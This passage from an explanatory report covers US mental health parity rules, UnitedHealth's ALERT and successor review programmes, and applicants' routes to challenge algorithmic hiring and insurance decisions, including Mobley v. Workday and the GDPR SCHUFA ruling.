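Federal rules then set two tests for financial limits such as co-payments, the fixed sums patients pay per visit. A plan may charge a co-payment for mental health care only if it charges one for "substantially all" medical care in the same class, meaning at least two-thirds, measured by what the plan expects to pay out. The co-payment also can't be higher than the "predominant" level, which applies to more than half of the medical care in that class that carries a co-payment.

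Suppose Ruth's plan expects to pay $1 million next year for in-network medical office visits.

| Co-payment per visit | Expected payments by the plan |
|---|---|
| None | $300,000 |
| $20 | $450,000 |
| $40 | $250,000 |

Co-payments apply to $700,000 of the $1 million, or 70%, so the plan may charge one for therapy. Of that amount, 64% carries the $20 co-payment, so the plan can charge Ruth at most $20 per session. It can't charge her $40 because a therapist is a specialist, which saves her $1,000 over 50 sessions. If the plan made another $50,000 of medical visits free, the share with a co-payment would fall to 65%, and therapy would have to be free too.

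The same tests apply to visit limits. A cap of 30 therapy sessions a year is lawful only if the plan also caps visits for at least two-thirds of its outpatient medical care, and few plans do.

### Limits that aren't numbers

Other limits are not numerical, such as requiring prior authorisation (the plan's approval before treatment starts) or setting conditions for providers to join the plan's network. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Agencies Announce Non-enforcement of 2024 Mental Health Parity Regulations* (2025) explains that plans must still follow the 2013 federal rule on these limits. Under that rule, a plan's reasoning for limiting mental health care must be comparable to its reasoning for limiting medical care, and it must apply the limit no more stringently to mental health care, on paper and in practice.

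For example, a plan might require prior authorisation for any outpatient service whose cost has risen by more than 10% a year. Both therapy and MRI scans exceed this threshold, so the design looks comparable. But software approves most scans within minutes, while therapy requests wait a week for a reviewer who approves eight sessions at a time. The plan applies the same standard more strictly to therapy, and comparing its documents would not reveal the difference.

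Since 2021, plans have had to write this comparison down and give it to regulators on request. The analysis has to name the limit, the factors behind it and the evidence for them, then show that the plan treats both kinds of care alike in practice. Federal health officials asked for 43 of these analyses in the latest reporting period, and NFP, a benefits consultancy, reports that none was sufficient when first submitted. According to Mercer's *Trump administration puts its stamp on mental health parity* (2026), the Labor Department and the federal health agency together made only 15 final findings of noncompliance in the two years to July 2025.

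Parity rules also don't require limits to be sensible. Federal law requires equal access but, as ProPublica points out in a guide to state protections, it doesn't require insurers to base their decisions on evidence-based guidelines. A plan could therefore comply even if its limits on therapy and physiotherapy were equally unreasonable.

### UnitedHealth's ALERT software

The best-documented use of software to limit therapy is by UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. *How UnitedHealth's Playbook for Limiting Mental Health Coverage Puts Countless Americans' Treatment at Risk* (Waldman, 2024), a ProPublica article, traces the history of the software, called ALERT, using court records, internal documents and interviews. ALERT began as a system for spotting patients at risk of suicide or substance use, but UnitedHealth later used it to find patients it thought were getting too much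 therapy.

At one point ALERT used more than 50 algorithms to search clinical and claims data, and it flagged up to 15% of patients in outpatient treatment. Triggers included therapy twice a week for six weeks and more than 20 sessions in six months, a threshold that a patient with weekly appointments passes in week 21. The software also flagged therapists who worked more than eight hours a day, worked at weekends or gave most of their clients the same diagnosis.

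A licensed clinician, whom UnitedHealth called a care advocate, phoned the therapist and asked scripted questions about whether the treatment was necessary. If the answers didn't satisfy the advocate, a psychologist held a second call, which typically lasted less than 12 minutes, and could end the cover. Regulators alleged that the company pushed advocates to get treatment changed, or refer the therapist for a second call, in 20% of cases. In New York alone, UnitedHealth refused to pay for more than 34,000 sessions, worth about $8 million, between 2013 and 2020.

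The Labor Department and New York's attorney general both sued UnitedHealth in August 2021. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's summary of the federal complaint, the department alleged that UnitedHealth ran the algorithm on nearly all outpatient psychotherapy but used a similar check on very few medical services. For therapy outside its network, UnitedHealth allegedly started from the physician's rate and took off 25% for psychologists and 35% for counsellors with a master's degree, but made no deduction for most medical staff who weren't physicians, such as physical therapists. If the physician's rate was $200, the plan would recognise only $130 for a counsellor, and the patient could have to make up the difference.

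The company settled within days of the complaint. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *United Behavioral Health, United Healthcare Insurance Co. plans to pay $15.6M*, it agreed to pay $13.6 million to patients and $2,084,249 in penalties. Epstein Becker Green breaks down the patients' share as $10 million for a private class action, $2.5 million for the federal claims and $1.1 million for New York's. Becker's Payer Issues' *New York attorney general awards $13.6M to consumers denied mental healthcare coverage* reports that the money had been paid out by May 2022. Almost $8 million of it went to more than 20,000 New Yorkers, an average of about $400 each at most. The whole settlement equalled about seven hours of UnitedHealth's profit at its rate in the first quarter of 2021, when it made $4.9 billion.

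UnitedHealth agreed to stop using ALERT to limit care without admitting liability (Insurance Journal, 2021), and no court decided whether the software broke the law. The regulators' court filings didn't address whether the refused sessions were medically necessary. An insurer could reasonably review long courses of treatment because some therapy continues after it stops helping, but that reason also applies to physiotherapy and doesn't explain why the company scrutinized psychotherapy so much more closely.

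### The programme that followed

The settlement covered only plans under federal or New York supervision. California's regulator and the Massachusetts attorney general had already restricted ALERT, but only within their own states. More than 50 state and federal bodies oversee parts of UnitedHealth's business.

In November 2024, Waldman reported that Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages its mental health cover, was running a similar programme called Outpatient Care Engagement. It flagged patients who had more than 30 sessions in eight months or went twice a week for six weeks. Someone with weekly appointments would pass the first limit in week 31. According to company documents, the programme flagged up to 10% of cases, and managing such "outliers" was estimated to contribute to savings of up to $52 million.

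The programme did two kinds of review. In about 20 state Medicaid programmes, staff held "consultations" with therapists. In joint plans for people with both Medicare and Medicaid, in about 18 states and Washington, D.C., staff questioned whether routine therapy was medically necessary and could refuse to pay for it. The federal parity law doesn't cover those joint plans.

Optum (2024) replied that the programme was "separate and distinct" from ALERT, which it had discontinued. It described the consultations as voluntary conversations about complex cases that never lead to a refusal, and said all its programmes comply with parity law. Tennessee's Medicaid agency described the consultations the same way. But these statements don't address the concern about the other reviews. Jordan Bracht, an Oklahoma therapist, had two patients on a joint plan who needed therapy twice a week. A caller told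 her that if she didn't respond within a week, a reviewer would decide using the information available. There seem to be no public figures on how many patients have lost therapy through the programme, so its effect is much harder to judge than ALERT's.

### Rules on AI in coverage decisions

The most prominent lawsuit over software in coverage decisions concerns older people's Medicare plans, not mental health care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case, which patients' families filed in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care. The case has survived a major challenge, and the company has had to hand over internal information. The remaining claims are mainly for breach of contract, because the plan documents promised that clinical staff would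 make the decisions. A patient could make a similar claim if an algorithm cut off her therapy and her plan contained such a promise.

Some states now regulate the software directly. Since 1 January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified clinician to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Software used in these reviews must also use information about the patient's own clinical circumstances, not just group data.

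Requiring a human decision would have done little about ALERT, because clinicians already made the refusals. The harm came from which patients the software sent to them and from the pressure on them to cut care. The rule about group data comes closer to addressing this, since a count of sessions shows little about the patient, but an insurer could reply that it uses the count only to choose whom to call. Parity law seems better suited to the problem, because regulators can ask which kinds of care the software flags, regardless of who signs the refusal.

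Patients can also be worse off when a plan doesn't use software. In September 2026, the Labor Department published a list of warning signs for plans. According to *Trump administration narrows mental health parity enforcement focus* in Becker's Behavioral Health, one is approving medical care automatically but handling mental health requests by hand.

### Evidence of unequal access

Regulators rarely see how a plan treats each request, so researchers usually use large sets of insurance claims to compare how often patients leave the network for mental health care and for medical care. In 2024, RTI International, a research institute, did this with claims from 2019 to 2021 for more than 22 million people with private insurance. Patients went out of network 3.5 times as often to see a mental health or addiction clinician as to see a medical one. For office visits within the network, plans paid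 medical clinicians 22% more on average.

Claims data don't include people who gave up looking for care or paid a therapist themselves without filing a claim, so the true gap in access is probably wider than the 3.5 figure.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump administration takes on mental health parity*, reports that the Kennedy Forum, an advocacy group, analysed data from four major insurance networks and found that they paid 16% to 59% less for mental health and addiction treatment than for physical health care. Four networks can't represent the whole market, but the wide range suggests that low pay is partly individual insurers' choice.

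For a report published in December 2023, the New York attorney general's staff posed as patients and called nearly 400 mental health providers listed in the directories of 13 health plans. They couldn't get an appointment with 86% of them, because the provider was unreachable, had left the network or wasn't taking new patients. Regulators call such listings ghost networks. The staff didn't make matching calls to medical specialists, so the test doesn't show whether the mental health listings were worse than others. The California Department of Managed Health Care found 11 violations in UnitedHealthcare's mental health services between June 2022 and May 2024, some of them over how soon patients could get appointments.

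A network with too few therapists can cost Ruth far more than a high co-payment. Suppose no therapist in her network is free and she sees one outside it who charges $150 a session. Her plan pays 60% of the $100 it recognises, so she pays the remaining $90. Over 50 sessions that comes to $4,500, compared with $1,000 at the $20 co-payment.

Insurers point to a shortage of therapists. Bettelheim reports that 154 million Americans live in areas without enough mental health professionals, and many therapists don't take insurance. The shortage is real, but low fees are one reason therapists stay out of networks. A plan that raises its fees when it runs short of anaesthetists but not when it runs short of psychiatrists is treating the two differently, which the parity act forbids.

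### The 2024 rule

Under the 2013 rule, unequal results don't by themselves prove a violation. In September 2024 the Biden administration issued a new rule that gave results much more weight. Plans would have had to collect data on outcomes such as refusals and out-of-network use, and act if the data showed a material difference in access. They would also have had to offer "meaningful benefits" for each mental health condition they covered. At employer plans, a person legally responsible for the plan would have had to certify that they had chosen and monitored competent people to do the comparative analysis.

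The ERISA Industry Committee, which represents large employers, sued in January 2025, arguing that the rule went beyond what Congress had authorised and gave plans too little time to comply. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a group of insurers, also feared an increase in care that clinicians wouldn't recommend. Employers complained to Axios that they could be liable for gaps they don't control, such as a local shortage of psychiatrists.

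The American Psychiatric Association (2026) defended the rule and called the government's retreat from it a step away from true enforcement. The strongest argument for the rule is that plans write the documents that regulators review. In the MRI example, those documents looked fair, but data on waiting times and refusals would have shown the difference.

The employers are right that a gap in outcomes can have an innocent cause, but the rule didn't treat a gap as conclusive proof. It asked plans to respond to the gap, much as a low selection ratio in hiring is a reason to examine a screen more closely. *Parity and… Building a Better Behavioral Health System* (2026), from the Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness, which represents companies that manage mental health cover, asks for legal protection for plans that meet objective standards, for example by expanding their networks or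 reaching performance benchmarks. This proposal would also need data on outcomes, because a plan could hardly show that it had reached a benchmark without measuring access.

On 15 May 2025, the three federal departments responsible announced that they would not enforce the new parts of the rule until 18 months after the lawsuit ends. Their *Statement of U.S. Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services* (2025) also encouraged states to do the same. In March 2026 the departments told the court that they would stop defending the rule and propose a replacement with "significant revisions" by 31 December. They had not published the proposal by mid-October.

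| Requirement | Position since May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds and more-than-half tests for co-payments and visit caps | In force |
| Comparable design and no stricter application of other limits | In force, under the 2013 rule |
| Written comparative analysis | In force, because Congress enacted it |
| Collecting and acting on outcome data | Not enforced |
| "Meaningful benefits" for each covered condition | Not enforced |
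| Certification by the person responsible for the plan | Not enforced |

IMA's *MHPAEA* (2025), a notice to employers, confirms the last four rows. The Labor Department has narrowed its enforcement. In a bulletin to staff on 8 September 2026, it listed its priorities as treatment exclusions, reviews of medical necessity, and the adequacy of networks. Rosanes (2026), in *Mental health parity enforcement is live*, explains that the department will concentrate on blanket exclusions that apply only to mental health and addiction care. An example would be a plan's exclusion of all residential treatment for depression when it pays for residential rehabilitation after a stroke.

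The department also lacks clear power over the companies that run employers' plans. Epstein Becker Green notes that in the UnitedHealth case the department had to show that the insurer had taken on the employers' legal duties towards patients. A bill that Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced on 30 June 2026 would let the department hold insurers directly responsible and give it more money for enforcement.

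State regulators can sometimes do more. According to a letter from the American Psychiatric Association (2025), Georgia's insurance commissioner fined 22 insurers a total of over $20 million after audits found more than 6,000 parity violations. That is more than the whole UnitedHealth settlement of 2021. But states generally can't regulate plans that employers fund themselves, so Ruth's protection depends partly on whether her employer funds its own plan, which she may not know.

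### India's parity duty

Section 21(4) of India's Mental Healthcare Act 2017 requires every insurer to provide medical insurance for mental illness "on the same basis" as for physical illness. The Act took effect in May 2018, and the insurance regulator told insurers to comply that August.

Insurers were slow to comply. In 2021 the Delhi High Court decided *Shikha Nischal v. National Insurance Company*, in which a state-owned insurer had refused to pay for a woman's hospital treatment for schizoaffective disorder because her policy excluded psychiatric illness. The court ruled for her and held that insurers could no longer rely on such exclusions. In October 2022 the regulator issued another instruction, giving insurers until the end of that month to confirm that all their products covered mental illness. There seems to be no published audit of how many claims they have paid since.

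The phrase "on the same basis" also limits what patients can demand. Most Indian health policies pay mainly for hospital treatment, so an insurer can exclude weekly therapy as long as it also excludes doctor's visits for physical illness. Ruth, who has never been in hospital, would have to pay for her own therapy in India despite having equal cover.

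## How a rejected applicant can challenge the decision

Ruth can challenge both the employer's rejection and the 50% loading on her life cover. Her options in each case depend partly on what she said when she applied.

### Whether to tell an employer

In the hiring experiments, applicants who disclosed a mental health condition got fewer interviews. But not disclosing can weaken a later claim, because an employer has no duty to accommodate a condition it doesn't know about.

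People who already have a job mostly report that telling their manager about a mental health issue went well. In *Workers' Decisions to Disclose a Mental Health Issue to Managers*, Dewa, van Weeghel and colleagues (2021) analysed a 2018 survey of Dutch workers, 332 of whom had, or had once had, a mental health issue. Of these, 73.2% had told their manager.

| | Told their manager (243) | Did not tell (89) |
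|---|---|---|
| Good experience | 213 (88%) | 75 (84%) |
| Bad experience | 30 (12%) | 14 (16%) |

Most people were content with their choice, and the gap between 88% and 84% could be chance. Many of those who told their manager had a good relationship with them, so the figures don't show what would happen to someone who told a hostile manager. Fourteen people, nearly 6% of those who told, reported losing their job as a result. The true share may be higher, because the survey went to people whose main activity was paid work and so missed anyone who lost a job this way and hadn't found another. Dutch employers also pay sick staff for up to two years, which gives them a strong reason to help.

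An applicant has no relationship with the employer to rely on. *Expectations of Mental Illness Disclosure Outcomes in the Work Context* (van Beukering, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from all 1,224 workers in the same survey, most of whom had never had a mental illness. If adjustments at work could help, 93% would advise a friend to tell their manager about a mental illness. But 65% would advise against telling an unfamiliar employer at a job interview, and 59% would advise against telling an employer when a temporary contract was about to end. These are opinions, but they agree with the hiring experiments.

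Ruth feels well and can do the work as it stands, so she has little to gain by mentioning her depression before she has an offer. If an employer asks everyone about health after making an offer, she should answer truthfully, because she could later lose the job over a false answer.

### Asking for an accommodation

Ruth's main reason to mention her condition earlier would be that it makes a test harder for her. If she needs a quiet room for the test, she should ask by email so that she can prove when the employer learned of her condition. The ADA also forbids employers to punish an applicant for asking in good faith, even if a court later decides that the applicant has no disability.

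If the employer ignores her request and rejects her because of the test score, she can sue over both the ignored request and the score. The ignored request is much easier to prove because she already has the emails.

### False answers to an insurer

Ruth can't keep quiet with an insurer in the same way, because the application form asks her directly. If she denies having had depression and the insurer finds out, it may be able to cancel the policy or refuse a claim, even one unrelated to her mental health.

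In most American states, a life insurer can cancel a policy over a false answer on the application only during the first two years, and only if the answer mattered to its decision to issue the policy. After that it usually has to pay, though some states make an exception for fraud. Investigators check early claims closely, so grieving families are often the ones who discover the problem.

Under Britain's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, an insurer may cancel the policy and keep the premiums if the customer deliberately or recklessly gave a false answer. If the customer was only careless, the outcome depends on what the insurer would have done with the right answer. Suppose Ruth paid £20 a month for £200,000 of cover but would have paid £28 if she had mentioned her depression. The insurer can reduce the payout to 20/28 of the full amount, about £143,000. If it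 would have refused to cover her, it can reject the claim but must normally return the premiums.

An applicant who isn't sure whether six sessions of counselling count as "treatment" should mention them and keep a copy of the form, in case of a dispute like the one the insurer TAL lost in Australia.

### Getting the reasons in the United States

American employers generally don't have to explain why they rejected someone. The main federal law that can force some disclosure is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It applies when a company collects or evaluates information about people and sells reports on them for decisions about jobs, insurance or loans. The law calls such a company a consumer reporting agency.

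An employer that buys a background report on an applicant must first get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute mistakes with the agency that produced it, which usually has 30 days to investigate.

Insurers have a similar duty when they refuse someone or charge her more because of a report. They must name the agency that supplied it and tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy of her file. The same rules cover reports from companies that sell prescription histories. In 2007 the FTC brought cases against two of these companies, Milliman and Ingenix, for failing to tell insurers about these duties. Ruth can also request her files from Milliman and MIB for free once a year, even if no insurer has turned her down.

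Honest applicants may not receive this notice. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an insurer has to send one only if the report affected the price. Ruth declared her antidepressant on the form, and the pharmacy search only confirmed it. If the insurer would have charged the same loading on her answers alone, it owes her no notice under the Act. California and several other states have separate laws that let applicants ask an insurer for its specific reasons.

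The Act is also more useful for correcting facts than for challenging conclusions. If Ruth's file listed an antipsychotic she had never taken, she could have it removed. But the Act doesn't require an agency to reveal risk scores, and she can't dispute the rule that raised her price because of a correctly recorded prescription. Someone who takes an antidepressant for migraine would do better to send the underwriter a letter from her doctor.

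### Whether a hiring score is a consumer report

Applicants are now trying to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act against hiring software. In January 2026, job seekers in California sued Eightfold AI, which supplies recruitment software, under the Act. They allege that it used unverified third-party information to build reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, and ranked them by "likelihood of success" (HR Dive, 2026). Eightfold has said it uses data that candidates share or its customers supply.

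The argument will probably be over whether Eightfold produces its own reports or only gives employers a tool for sorting their applications. If the software scored only the CV that Ruth sent to the employer, the supplier could reasonably compare it to a spreadsheet. If it added information from her social media profiles, the supplier would look much more like an agency that compiles files on people. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in October 2024 saying that algorithmic hiring scores can be consumer reports, but withdrew it in May 2025.

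A win for the job seekers would help applicants like Ruth more than many discrimination rulings would. The job seekers only have to prove that the company sold reports without following the rules, not that the software treated anyone unfairly. If they won, employers would have to warn applicants before rejecting them because of a report, so applicants would at least learn that the report existed.

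### Getting the reasons in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, anyone can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. Article 22 also gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the applicant can usually contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data.

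Companies used to be able to argue that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to them, because the supplier only produced a score and a person at its customer made the decision. The EU's highest court closed much of this gap in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

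The case concerned credit, but the reasoning fits a hiring score. If a recruiter reads only the top 30 of 400 ranked applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 370. The supplier would argue that the employer chose how many to read, but that argument would be stronger if recruiters regularly looked further down the list.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the same court ruled on how much a company must explain. The company has to describe, in a way the person can understand, how it used her data to reach the result, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that the company could show how different data would have changed the outcome. For Ruth, the useful explanation would be that she scored 69, needed 75, and would have passed with a gap of seven months instead of ten. If the company claims that its method is a trade secret, a regulator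 or court has to weigh that claim against her right to know.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its restrictions on fully automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed most of them, provided that people can get information about them, challenge them and have a person review them. The older restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. They might not cover a system that lowers an applicant's score for an employment gap, because the gap is only a proxy for health information.

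### Where to complain, and by when

An applicant who waits for an explanation of the rejection may never get one, and can lose a good claim by missing the time limit. The table gives the main routes for a challenge and their time limits as of December 2026.

| Decision | First step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Job, United States (ADA) | Charge with the EEOC | 180 days, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law; then 90 days to sue after the EEOC's notice |
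| Job, California | Civil Rights Department | Three years; then one year to sue after its notice |
| Job, Illinois | Department of Human Rights | Two years |
| Job, Great Britain | Acas, the conciliation service, then an employment tribunal | Three months less a day, until the six-month limit in the Employment Rights Act 2025 takes effect |
| Insurance, United States | State insurance department | Varies by state |
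| Insurance, Great Britain | The insurer, then the Financial Ombudsman Service | Six months from the insurer's final reply; for a court claim, six months less a day from the decision |
| Insurance, Australia | Australian Human Rights Commission | Two years; then 60 days to go to court after the Commission closes the complaint |

In the United States, an applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under the ADA's employment rules. The agency has retreated from disparate impact, but she can still sue, because she gets a notice of her right to sue even if it closes the charge without investigating. She should name the software supplier in the charge as well as the employer, since courts generally allow lawsuits only against parties named in the charge. The web address of the application page often reveals the supplier.

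Filing early also protects the evidence, because federal rules require employers to keep application records for only a year unless someone files a charge. California requires them to keep records from automated systems for four years.

US state insurance departments can make an insurer explain its decision, though they rarely order it to issue a policy. The Australian Human Rights Commission has a more useful power: it can require an insurer to disclose the source of the data behind a decision. A complaint can therefore help an applicant who suspects the insurer has no data decide whether to go to court.

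### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who has anxiety and depression, brought a major lawsuit over hiring software. He is Black, over 40 and has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

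The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it, and she allowed part of the second to proceed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected less than an hour later. Many applications required a Workday-branded assessment or a personality test, and he alleges that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on these. At this stage a judge must assume the allegations are true and decide only whether they could support a claim.

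Workday argued that it merely sells software and that the discrimination laws apply to employers. Lin disagreed. Those laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a supplier can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a supplier that secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling its customers. The employers couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination they didn't know about, so if the supplier weren't liable either, nobody would be. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job.

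Under Lin's ruling, a company isn't an agent just because an employer uses its spreadsheet to remove older applicants, since the employer makes the choice. Lin also rejected Mobley's argument that Workday is an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, leaving his disparate impact claims. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court seems to have reviewed it.

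A hundred rejections persuaded Lin that the claim was plausible, but they would be weak proof at trial. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to figures the plaintiffs take from a Workday witness, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone with average chances would get no offers from 100 applications about one time in 2,700. With so many applicants, many would have such a record through bad luck alone, and people with that record are the most likely to sue.

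### The 2025 ruling on age

In May 2025, Lin let other applicants join the case, but only on the age claim, so they cannot join it over depression. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been denied its recommendation. People must opt into this kind of group, called a collective, and more than 15,000 have.

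The order was an early step that let lawyers notify possible members. Lin reasoned that the central question, whether Workday's system puts older applicants at a disadvantage, would have the same answer for everyone. That is harder to say of disability, because software that penalises people with depression may have no effect on people with hearing loss.

### Whose illness the 2026 ruling concerned

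Three more plaintiffs joined Mobley, including Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor who has asthma. In March 2026 Lin dismissed Hughes's disability claim, because the complaint didn't explain how the software could discriminate against people with physical illnesses. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought it plausible that personality tests could reveal anxiety or depression but doubted that screening tools could detect cancer or asthma.

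Hughes's lawyers responded with a proxy theory, alleging that the software could pick up gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. On 22 June 2026, Lin let the amended claim go ahead. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she decided that the new allegations were within the changes she had allowed. She didn't decide whether the software works that way.

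Some coverage makes the ruling sound broader. The American Bazaar, for example, described a claim that the software can weed out "proxy indicators" of disabilities and illness. That theory is Hughes's and concerns physical illness, while Mobley's allegations about depression are based mainly on the tests. Still, Hughes's theory fits Ruth better, because she lost 20 points for ten months away from work, and the theory's logic is not limited to cancer.

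The same order let the plaintiffs bring claims under California's discrimination law even if they live elsewhere, because they allege that Workday runs its screening from its California headquarters. These state-law claims concern race, sex and age, not disability.

### Workday's defence

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would cover everyone in the group unless they opted out. Workday replied on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) describes its two filings, an opposition to nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability and a request that Lin break up the age collective.

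Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. The first filing discusses three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a CV with the job advert; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits the vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built them on different data, each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the age collective. Workday has told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability.

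The last point doesn't answer a disparate-impact claim, which can rest on a proxy. The point about customers is stronger. Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't. If the software were the cause, applicants should do worse at the 112. But the plaintiffs failed almost everywhere, so their accounts can't show a difference in rates. Showing one would require comparing how often disabled and other applicants got through at both kinds of employer.

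Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages. Neither BIN 1230's account of the plaintiffs' motion nor Bot Mutiny's account of the reply gives any figures for disabled applicants. None of the three features is a personality test, so even if the plaintiffs win on them, that might not settle whether such tests exclude people with depression. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

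### Why proof is so hard

The evidence that would settle the Mobley case is spread among different companies and is hard for the plaintiffs to get. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. According to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), the court also held that Workday doesn't control its customers' applicant data, because its contract says the customers own it. The plaintiffs may have to seek records from hundreds of employers, and few of those employers will know which applicants had depression.

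The case also shows how demanding such a lawsuit is for the applicants' lawyers. In January 2026, a week before their request for class certification was due, they asked for six more months. Lin said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's running list of reports on the case.

Ruth's screen-out claim would be simpler, because it depends only on her disability, her ability to do the job and the cause of her gap. Mobley's lawyers would have to address those questions for every member of a disability class.

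She would first have to find out that a score existed. She should keep the job advert, the version of the CV she sent and the rejection email, including the time it arrived. A reply within an hour suggests that software made the decision, though it may have applied a simple rule unrelated to her health, such as requiring a licence. If she sues the employer, her lawyer can demand the score, the cut-off and the rule. The employer will find it harder to refuse that demand for one applicant and one job than for a nationwide class.

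The money may not justify a lawsuit. A court would probably treat the deduction for Ruth's gap as a disparate-impact case under the ADA, in which an applicant can win lost pay, the job itself and her lawyer's fees, but not compensation for distress. If the job paid $36,000 a year and Ruth found a similar one after four months, she would be claiming $12,000 in lost pay. A refused accommodation can bring damages for distress as well, so a claim based on the email asking for a quiet room could be worth more than one based on the score.
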